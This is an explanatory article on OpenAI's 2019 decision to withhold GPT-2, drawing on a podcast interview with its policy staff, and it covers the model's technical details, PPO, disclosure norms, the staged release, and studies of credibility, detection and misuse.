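# OpenAI staff on withholding GPT-2 and publishing dual-use AI research (80,000 Hours, 2019)

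## What OpenAI announced and withheld on 14 February 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text-generating program called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The same day, three members of its policy staff recorded a long interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle large social problems. The interview came out on 19 March as episode 54, *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Most of the conversation is about AI policy in general, but the speakers kept returning to GPT-2 as their most immediate example.

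Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was a former Bloomberg reporter who wrote a weekly newsletter, *Import AI*. Miles Brundage, a research scientist on the policy team, had come from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Amanda Askell, also a research scientist working on policy, had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University. Clark and Brundage wrote *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced GPT-2, with five others. Askell's name appears on the update OpenAI added in May.

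When the interview was recorded, none of the three knew how the decision would turn out. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, Brundage says the team will be watching whether others reproduce the results, how quickly, and whether they publish. Clark jokes that he may leave the studio to find an email that turns him pale. The interview therefore records their reasons before any evidence came in, so a reader can check those reasons against later events. The three were also defending a decision their own employer had made only hours earlier.

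### How GPT-2 works

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a passage x as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the passage's tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Training adjusts the program's parameters (or weights, the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. To write, the program calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens of text at a time.

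OpenAI's researchers collected training text from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with at least three points from other users, which they took as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After they removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 gigabytes of text.

They trained four models of different sizes on this collection. The sizes first reported were slightly off. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report of that November, gives the smallest model 124 million parameters, where the original paper has 117 million. The table below gives both counts and two of the test results. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage that a human could complete only with at least 50 tokens of context.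 WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles and is scored by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Parameters, first reported | Parameters, later figure | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | On 14 February 2019 |
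|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 45.99% | 37.50 | released |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 55.48% | 26.37 | withheld |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 60.12% | 22.05 | withheld |
| 1,542 million | 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.24% | 17.48 | withheld |

The previous records on these two measures were 59.23% and 18.3. The model OpenAI released fell well short of both. Only the largest model beat both.

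The paper's main result is that the largest model set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them, which researchers call zero-shot. It did much worse than earlier systems on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark (a perplexity of 42.16 against 21.8). Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to the shuffling of sentences in that dataset, which destroys the long-range structure the model relies on.

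It was more surprising at the time that GPT-2 could attempt tasks, such as summarising, that nobody had trained it to do. People who write long posts online often add "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and then a short summary. To predict such posts well, a model must learn that a summary follows those letters. If someone types "TL;DR:" after a news article as an instruction, the model treats it as part of the text and continues with what tends to look like a summary.

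Radford and colleagues tried this on CNN and Daily Mail articles, letting the model produce 100 tokens and keeping the first three sentences. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the "TL;DR:" hint and 15.03 without it, so the hint helped. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, the article's first three sentences scored 31.55, and the best specialised system scored 32.75. The summaries also confused details, such as how many cars had been in a crash. The researchers described zero-shot performance as far from usable in practice.

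Clark used the same example in the interview, emphasising how OpenAI had learned of it. Staff trained the model only to predict the next word, and discovered by prodding it afterwards that it could summarise. A developer who learns of a system's abilities this way cannot list all its possible misuses before releasing it. OpenAI acknowledged this when it added applications "we can't yet anticipate" to the dangers it named.

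OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could write ordinary prose that stayed coherent for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

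OpenAI published the paper, the smallest of the four models, and code for sampling text from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code.

Each of these items lets an outsider do different things. Someone with the weights can run the model, copy it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, and the result could write product reviews on request with a chosen star rating. Someone with the data and the training code but no weights can produce the weights, given enough computing power. The paper doesn't include the weights, data or training code, but it describes much of how OpenAI made them, including the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary, the rule for selecting links, and the software that extracted text from the linked pages.

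OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results and release them. It claimed only that its approach would initially limit the set of organisations able to do so and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. The objection that others could rebuild GPT-2 does not by itself refute this modest claim. In the February post, OpenAI gave no timetable for the larger models and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to speak of a "staged release" in its May update.

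It named four malicious uses:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

People already did all of these things by hand. OpenAI argued that text generators, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It did not estimate how much cheaper, and it gave no case of anyone trying to use a language model for either. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI had been unsure at the time how best to characterise the risk. OpenAI's post also listed benefits that would come from the same model, including writing assistants, better dialogue systems and better speech recognition.

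### Responsible disclosure without a patch

OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a piece of software tells the maker privately before publishing, since attackers would read the description too. The two agree on a period of silence, and the maker writes a patch. The researcher publishes after users have had a chance to install it, when much of the danger has gone. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes this practice and notes that it also often protects the researcher from legal action by the maker.

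Very little of this carries over to GPT-2. A patch removes a defect and leaves the product working, but the model uses the same ability to write false news stories as true ones, so there is no separate defect to patch. Brundage said in the interview that nobody yet knew how to build a language system that was competent, narrow and free of potential for misuse. There is also no maker to warn. The people exposed are readers, email users and social network companies, and OpenAI could not send them an update. Once strangers had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not amend or recall those copies.

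Brundage and colleagues had already raised this difficulty in 2018, when they asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI systems and left the question open. They were asking about weaknesses inside AI systems, such as a program's tendency to misclassify doctored inputs, which at least resemble ordinary bugs. It is harder to say what patching would mean for a fluent text generator that works as intended.

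A delay can give other people time to prepare. OpenAI wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text found online, and it called for better technical and non-technical countermeasures. Solaiman and colleagues gave a similar reason in November, when they hoped that the intervening months had let people adjust to trusting what they read a little less. Public scepticism takes the place of a software patch here, but nobody can tell when enough people have become sceptical enough, so the analogy with software doesn't show when withholding should stop.

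Releasing a detailed paper with a small, weak model is much closer to another practice in computer security. Brundage and colleagues note that security researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit, so that others can study the problem without receiving a ready-made weapon.

### Openness in machine learning, and OpenAI's position in 2018

Machine-learning researchers at the time published more or less by default. Brundage and colleagues write that a large share of new work went straight online, in detail ranging from a rough outline to full source code, and that this openness let researchers build on one another's results. When researchers did hold something back, it was usually to protect intellectual property, for example because they feared a rival would get to the next result first. OpenAI departed from this habit when it withheld a trained model because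 of how others might misuse it, and said so in its announcement.

The same people had been discussing the idea for some time. The 2018 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which Brundage chaired with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Brundage is the first of the report's 26 authors, Clark is the third, and the last is Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who is also credited on the GPT-2 paper and the announcement. Askell attended the workshop but is not an author. Clark told Wiblin that the GPT-2 release was an attempt at the kind of experiment the report had recommended. Because Clark and Brundage helped write the report, it cannot count as independent support for the decision, though it explains where the decision came from.

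The report had not told anyone to withhold a model either. It asked whether it might be right to hold back or delay some findings for security reasons, stressed the benefits of openness, and declined to propose a specific solution. It did list arrangements worth studying, in which a laboratory could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, let people use a capability through a central service without handing over the underlying system, or share sensitive work only with organisations that met certain standards. The report also treated openness as a matter of degree, running from a vague description, through an outline of the program, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power an imitator needs. OpenAI can be read as having chosen two points on that scale, releasing a working program for the smallest model and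 a detailed description of the rest.

Brundage and colleagues warned that misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy whose real motive is commercial. They asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to give reasons in public, which OpenAI did. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could stop malicious use on their own, since compliance would be imperfect and well-funded actors could resort to espionage, but they thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable actors.

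OpenAI had already written in its Charter, a statement of principles for developing highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, that it currently published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, Clark (2018) described the Charter as recently published, so it came out about ten months before GPT-2. OpenAI repeated the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing in the February announcement and presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance of those concerns.

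OpenAI had therefore said in advance that it expected to publish less. But the sentence in the Charter includes no test for deciding which results to withhold. OpenAI had to decide about GPT-2 without one, and it wrote in the announcement that it was not sure the decision was right.

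## What Clark, Brundage and Askell argued in the interview

Askell argued against having a general test, and none of the three speakers supplied the one that the Charter lacked. She said that a rule such as "don't release your model" would probably do harm if the whole field adopted it, so laboratories have to decide case by case. Brundage added that the right choice depends on what others are doing. He said OpenAI might have decided differently about GPT-2 if it had known that someone else was about to release a model a hundred times bigger. Clark thought the uses of new AI methods were hard to foresee partly because the methods were becoming more general, and his example was the use of similar methods for a robot hand and a computer game.

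### A robot hand and a computer game

OpenAI trained two of its systems, Dactyl and OpenAI Five, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Dactyl turned a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until the block faced the required way. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy a structure in each other's base. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) report using the same PPO code for both systems, "without any modifications".

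PPO trains a policy, a neural network that takes in an observation s and assigns a probability to each possible action a. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe it, training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy acts, usually in many copies of a simulator at once, and the computer records every observation, action and reward.
2. A second network predicts how much reward each situation should lead to. By comparing this prediction with what followed, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, Â, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.
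3. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. It goes through the same batch of records several times.
4. Once an action's probability has moved far enough from where it started, the algorithm stops giving credit for moving it further. This is the clipping.

Clipping matters because the records describe how the old policy behaved. Schulman and colleagues found that an algorithm that keeps adjusting on the strength of one batch often makes changes so large that they wreck the policy. PPO therefore maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

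min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ), where r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here r is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function leaves r alone between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, and OpenAI Five used the same value. Suppose that the old policy chose some action with a probability of 0.10:

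| Advantage | New probability | r | r × Â | Clipped r × Â | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Raising the action's probability from 0.12 to 0.15 gains nothing if the action was good, and lowering it below 0.08 gains nothing if the action was bad. But if an update makes a bad action more probable, the full penalty applies, which is why the formula takes the smaller of the two values.

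Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. It also earned the most reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, more often performed best at the end of training. These results fit Clark's description of PPO as "robust", by which he meant that people can use it on many problems without much tuning and it will do okay at first.

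Clark gave what he called a "cartoonish" explanation of why one algorithm could both control a hand and play Dota 2. A hand has 20 or 30 joints, he said, and a Dota 2 player has 10 to 20 main actions. Both tasks also involve partial information. Someone holding an object feels it only where it touches the fingers, and a Dota 2 team sees the map only near its own units.

The comparison is loose on both points. Clark's two numbers measure different things, because one counts joints to set and the other counts actions to choose from. Dactyl chose one of 11 adjustments for each of 20 controls, about 12 times a second. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five had 8,000 to 80,000 actions available at an average moment. Clark was right that both problems involve hidden information, but the kinds are rather different.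 Andrychowicz and colleagues left out the touch sensors on Dactyl's hand because they could not simulate them well, and tracked the fingertips and the block with cameras instead. Dactyl therefore knew the block's position and orientation but had no direct information about things like its weight and how slippery it was, whereas OpenAI Five lacked the positions of enemies out of view.

The two systems shared a rule for updating a network and the code to run it on many machines. People had to supply the rest separately for each task. Dactyl's designers rewarded every turn towards the target, added 5 points for reaching it and took off 20 for dropping the block. OpenAI Five's designers used their knowledge of the game to reward things like gathering resources, and scripted some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. They trained it over ten months and modified the partly trained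 network more than twenty times as the game and their code changed. OpenAI Five beat the world champions on 13 April 2019, two months after the interview.

Controlling the physical hand was harder than the game comparison suggests. In simulation, Dactyl managed a median of 50 rotations in a row, the most the test allowed. On the real hand the median was 13, and it fell to 0 when the researchers did not vary the simulator's physics and other conditions during training. Clark said working with real robots had humbled OpenAI, and he recommended such work to anyone with firm views on how soon advanced AI would arrive. *EigenDEXplore* (October 2026) still used turning a cube in a robot hand as a benchmark to compare training methods.

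Wiblin asked whether hands and computer games just happened to be alike. Clark answered that the similarity was a general rule that would "come true over time", but two successes from one laboratory are weak evidence for that. His more modest claim, that inventors of such algorithms cannot predict all their uses, has held up better. For example, Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives their formula as background to a method for training language models.

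### A general method and a general model

Clark described PPO and then GPT-2 as inventions that would each enable vast numbers of uses. They are general in different senses. PPO is a general-purpose learning algorithm that can train one network to control the robot hand Dactyl and another to play Dota 2, but neither network can do the other's task. GPT-2 is a single trained model that attempts many tasks with the same parameters, depending on what the user types.

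The difference matters to a government that regulates AI by application, with separate rules for medical devices and cars, for example. To use PPO for something new, a developer has to build a simulator, choose a reward and pay for the training. The developer knows what the system is for, and the agency responsible for that application can require tests before anyone uses it. Regulating PPO itself would achieve little, because it is a published formula that takes only a few lines of code to add to earlier methods.

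Users of a model like GPT-2 choose its application after the developer has finished, so they can commit fraud with a model that wasn't trained for it. An agency that polices fraud can still pursue them, but there may be a great many, and the only earlier chance to intervene is when the model is released. In 2019 this was mostly a future concern, because GPT-2 did most such tasks badly. Brundage explained that OpenAI could not avoid the problem by releasing a narrower model, because GPT-2's strength came from the size and variety of its training text.

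### Cheap copies and old crimes

Brundage distinguished how capable a system is from the properties it has simply because it is software. A trained model is easy to copy and can work much faster than a person. GPT-2 impressed him because its samples were coherent and because it could produce them at a superhuman rate. On this view, a model that writes no better than a mediocre human could still do harm.

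Wiblin objected that people could already do most of what the three feared. Phishing was very easy, and snipers had long been able to kill from a distance without getting caught. Brundage replied that making an old crime much easier can change its economics. Clark expected that if AI cut the cost of phishing to a hundredth, different kinds of people would take it up. He thought drones had already shown this effect, because fighters could get them faster and more cheaply than sniper rifles, and armies then had to protect their soldiers against small drones carrying grenades. Askell thought such crimes weren't more common partly because they take effort and partly because laws and other institutions deter them, and that new technology could weaken either restraint.

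This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on numbers that nobody had. Clark's factor of a hundred was an illustration, and easily produced text helps a criminal only if writing took most of the effort. Brundage said people were "flying in the dark" about the most likely misuse of GPT-2 because they had no good record of what anyone did with weaker models.

Clark doubted that developers could name the right dangers. He said commentators had worried about deepfakes (synthetic images or video of real people) in politics and had paid too little attention to men who used them to humiliate former partners. He thought many predicted misuses would turn out not to matter much, a doubt that applies equally to the four misuses OpenAI had listed the same day. Clark also feared that someone would ruin public conversation by flooding it with text, even if the text made no sense. The small version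 of GPT-2 could already produce incoherent text in bulk, so withholding the larger versions did little to reduce that danger.

### Later systems, politics and the military

Wiblin said that most of those present cared about AI mainly because of its long-term effects. GPT-2 was useful practice only if early problems resemble later ones. Brundage thought they did, and called the distinction between short-term and long-term concerns "super overblown", though he had helped to spread it in an earlier article for 80,000 Hours. He said the problems have a similar structure and plausibly involve the same organisations, and that the same measures might help with both, such as building links between laboratories or managing access to computing power. He blamed the distinction on an overconfident belief that AI would seem unimportant until it suddenly became enormously important, and he saw growing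 evidence that the change would be more gradual.

Askell agreed that many issues carry over to later systems, but she cautioned against concluding that solving today's problems would also solve the later ones. Development could speed up unexpectedly in some area, and careful studies of earlier systems might then not prepare a laboratory for what it had to do. Slow public deliberation over GPT-2 is therefore good preparation only if laboratories also have time to deliberate over later models.

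Any publication norm also needs rival laboratories to follow it. Askell, who was studying competition between AI developers, argued that a race need not be hostile. Small changes to the payoffs in a game-theoretic model can turn a ruthless contest into one where players cooperate on safety, especially if they share the benefits and can communicate. She pointed out that airlines compete without racing to the bottom on safety. But airlines work under strict safety regulation that AI developers in 2019 did not face. When Wiblin raised the case of a for-profit company, Askell said that safe systems were generally in a developer's interest too, but acknowledged that this might be too optimistic.

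Clark thought one of the biggest recent changes was that people who worked in AI had come to see it as political. Google employees had protested against the use of AI in drones, and Microsoft and Amazon employees had protested over facial recognition. Senator Ben Sasse had introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes. Clark said the 2016 US election had brought in an administration whose goals often conflicted with AI researchers' values, which made them ask who might apply their work and how. He said this political context helped lead OpenAI to its new release strategy.

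Clark then argued that AI researchers should talk more to the armed forces, a view he warned might annoy his colleagues. He said militaries would adopt AI whatever researchers thought of it. If researchers had treated them as adversaries, the US and China might one day deploy swarms of autonomous drones in the South China Sea and ignore advice on how to make them safe. Clark conceded that such conversations carry an information hazard, meaning that the information could help someone do harm. He wanted to share safety methods without improving military capability, but the two are hard to separate, because a drone swarm that reliably does what its commanders intend is safer in one sense and also a better weapon.

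### Announcing a danger in public

Wiblin asked whether OpenAI was among the first to publish an AI result without the code needed to replicate it. Brundage said that others had held back results, models and code before, but not explicitly over concerns about misuse and openly to encourage debate. He wanted to establish this as a norm at AI laboratories. Stating a reason in public has some value, because outsiders can dispute it and hold the company to it next time. But they could not check this reason without the larger models.

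Clark said OpenAI had done something like a lawn mower company building its publicity around the fact that its mower sometimes drips oil on the grass, which most manufacturers would not do. Journalists felt that the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he wanted to see whether a frank announcement would lead to a better discussion. The idea came partly from his years as an investigative reporter, when he looked for things that everyone discussed in private but nobody mentioned in public. AI researchers told him privately that very large models sometimes disturbed them, but they worried that saying so publicly would make them seem alarmist, set off a collapse in enthusiasm for AI, or break their employers' rules on talking to the press.

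The lawn mower is a poor comparison in one important way, because customers who hear about a leak will think less of the mower. GPT-2 seemed dangerous because it wrote well, so a warning about the danger was also praise for the product. OpenAI did publish some things that a plain advertisement would have left out, including the model's failures and how many attempts it took to get the samples. But most readers had to take the company's word for what the largest model could do. Whatever Clark's motives were, the announcement both informed the public and advertised OpenAI.

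Clark's experiment also had no clear way of failing. He said he would be glad if the research community decided that OpenAI had been slightly too extreme, because that would show where researchers stood, and also glad if other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. If both count as success, the reaction cannot show whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. Clark also described a worse outcome, in which OpenAI's statements push others to race for the same capabilities. He expected the evidence of that to be in classified budgets he would never see.

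Askell argued that OpenAI was being honest, because it was not comfortable releasing the model and said so. People who disagreed could at least see roughly how it had reached its decision. She was equally worried that the field could lose credibility by being too secretive, and she wanted researchers to stop treating complete openness and complete closure as the only choices. This is the most defensible of the three arguments, since it doesn't depend on how the press behaves. But OpenAI could not be fully open about its reasoning. Clark said he would be "a little cagey" about future misuses because he didn't want to give people ideas. He also said that before the announcement OpenAI had consulted people in and around several governments and let them try the model. This had improved its understanding of the threat, but the public did not hear what those people had said.

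Clark expected that part of AI research would eventually no longer be published openly, much as good papers on making flu viruses more dangerous are hard to find. He wanted that part to be as small as possible, because secrecy slows science. Brundage was more doubtful about lessons from biology. He thought the 2018 report on malicious use had probably expected too much from other fields, and that people might learn little about a language model from an old case study of an influenza virus.

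### The hosts' closing discussion

Wiblin recorded a short conversation about the reaction with two 80,000 Hours colleagues, Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson. Bowerman described several days of argument on Twitter. Some researchers insisted that science should be open and reproducible, while others thought it useful for a lab to try being more cautious. Many also disliked headlines about an algorithm "too dangerous to release", which they found hysterical. Such coverage counts against Clark's hope for a better discussion.

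Hutchinson had heard people call the announcement a publicity stunt. Bowerman thought genuine concern was a much more plausible explanation, although he agreed that the decision had brought OpenAI extra attention. He had been fooled by a Facebook post of Askell's whose second paragraph came from GPT-2. His main criticism was that OpenAI could have given a couple of other research groups the full code and data to try to reproduce the results. By his account, OpenAI had let certain media outlets type in text and see what the model wrote, without giving them its weights.

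Wiblin asked whether OpenAI should have waited for a more dangerous model. Bowerman thought it was a reasonable time to start the conversation. Clark was less sure of the timing when he looked back in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as writing that people can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to time it correctly.

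## How the staged release went, February to November 2019

OpenAI released the three withheld models one at a time. The last came out on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after the announcement.

| Month | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | the technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | text samples from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
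| August | 774 million | the first version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | the updated report and a stronger detector |

The samples that OpenAI published in May let researchers who had no access to the larger models train programs to recognise their writing.

A group at Brown University published a copy of the largest model in August, and OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that others had since released larger models. It kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Anyone determined to misuse such a model could already get one elsewhere, so for at least the last two months of the release OpenAI was mainly testing a procedure.

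### The partners and their contract

Four research groups worked with OpenAI before the full release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Partners signed a legal agreement to receive the model, used it through a secure interface, or did both.

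Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement. A partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its own contract, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting to a publisher. Publication required OpenAI's approval, which could be refused only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

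The safety condition formally barred OpenAI from blocking a result merely because it was embarrassing. But the summary mentions no one outside OpenAI who judged what counted as a safety problem, so much of the evidence about GPT-2's risks came from OpenAI or from groups that needed its permission to publish.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two rounds of tests. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its opening, and people picked the most readable results (three or four stories out of 20 according to one note in the report, two or three out of 25 according to another). Readers rated the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to the real articles.

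In the second round, Kreps and McCain no longer had a person pick out the best stories, because that selection improves the results. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant.

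Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine had written the story. Many noticed errors and explained them away, but one objected that a story from the 355-million-parameter model mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

OpenAI wrote that the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the last one. This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the larger model's advantage lay mostly in its best stories, which are the ones a human forger would choose, although the first round had found no such advantage. Second, OpenAI was comparing the model with one it had released three months earlier, and that release had brought the bigger jump in credibility. A developer that always compares a new model with its own last one can take many small steps without ever asking whether the total is acceptable.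 All 900 stories in the second round also started from the same sentence about one event, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

Middlebury's researchers tested a more specialised misuse by fine-tuning GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. They then compared the vocabulary and topics of the generated text with those of the originals. Each version quickly learned the language of its ideology, with occasional lapses. The white supremacist version once produced several lines of argument against Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training text had included such arguments in order to refute them. The study did not show that anyone would find the imitations persuasive, and the researchers had not yet carried out a planned survey of readers.

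### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's simple detector counted words and pairs of words. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it identified the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74% when the models sampled from all possible next tokens. When they sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%, because the text was more predictable. Someone trying to avoid detection could sample from all the tokens.

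OpenAI built the stronger detector by fine-tuning a language model called RoBERTa, and it was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. Short passages were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words, longer than many social media posts.

Even 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because half of the test passages were synthetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 10,000 posts are synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. It would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and 495 of the 9,900 human posts. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, would be correct, so a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly be deleting posts written by people.

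OpenAI therefore said that 95% was not enough for a detector to work alone. It recommended combining detection with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. Middlebury found that a detector could also be useful if it missed most synthetic text but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators have good reason to look at the account.

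### Who might misuse GPT-2, and what OpenAI saw

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three tiers:

- people with few skills and resources, who may have ideological motives or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor

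OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. By November some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that they were writing code for it. The researchers thought the press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the early talk. If so, Clark's policy of announcing the danger frankly had a small drawback, because it gave the idea to some of the people he was worried about.

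This monitoring covered the first two tiers much better than the third. Solaiman and colleagues considered third-tier groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. They wrote that such groups are notoriously hard to observe, though they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to opposing third-tier groups and would support outside specialists instead.

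The quiet forums can't show whether the delay prevented any harm. The delay may have worked, the misuse may have happened out of sight, or the model may have been of little use to criminals, in which case OpenAI could have released it in February with the same result. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything at once, but the staged releases offer a weak comparison. Misuse by amateurs might have become visible as better models came out, and OpenAI saw none. This makes it somewhat more likely that the model was of little use to amateurs, but it is almost no evidence about states.

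### Hype and access for researchers

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful attention. Its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released it. The researcher Zachary Lipton was harsher, suggesting that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019).

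Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, explains why this suspicion was so hard to dispel. OpenAI's warning was also praise for its own model, so many researchers read it as a claim to scientific credit, and university researchers already felt that company laboratories took too much of the credit. One critic joked that GPT-2 had improved on the previous WikiText-103 record by 0.8 and was therefore dangerous.

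Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff suggest that they were worried about misuse and also wanted to lead the discussion. A senior member, whom he calls Cameron, remembered colleagues becoming alarmed at samples of fake news in the winter of 2018–19, and people urging OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections. Cameron also said that the decision was partly symbolic. In January 2019 Google researchers had written that a related system might generate realistic long articles, and Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." These are recollections from people with a reputation to defend, but the admission that they wanted to lead the discussion is unflattering, which makes it more believable.

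Many researchers also complained that they could have helped to study the risks if OpenAI had let them. Shevlane found that when OpenAI had to choose between giving researchers access and limiting the model's spread, it limited the spread. OpenAI only partly addressed the complaint by releasing smaller models, publishing samples and forming four partnerships. Each partnership took long negotiations, and researchers outside them could not examine the largest model until November. Whittlestone and Ovadya also worry that restricted publication may concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries.

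Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, believe the backlash made OpenAI adopt a staged release. This is plausible, since the February announcement contained no plan for later stages. They call OpenAI's study of the consequences commendable, but point out that it was voluntary and that many institutions could not afford to do the same.

### The copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that it took about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free through a programme for researchers. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

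Leahy then talked to Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who persuaded him not to release the model. Leahy came to think that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous system.

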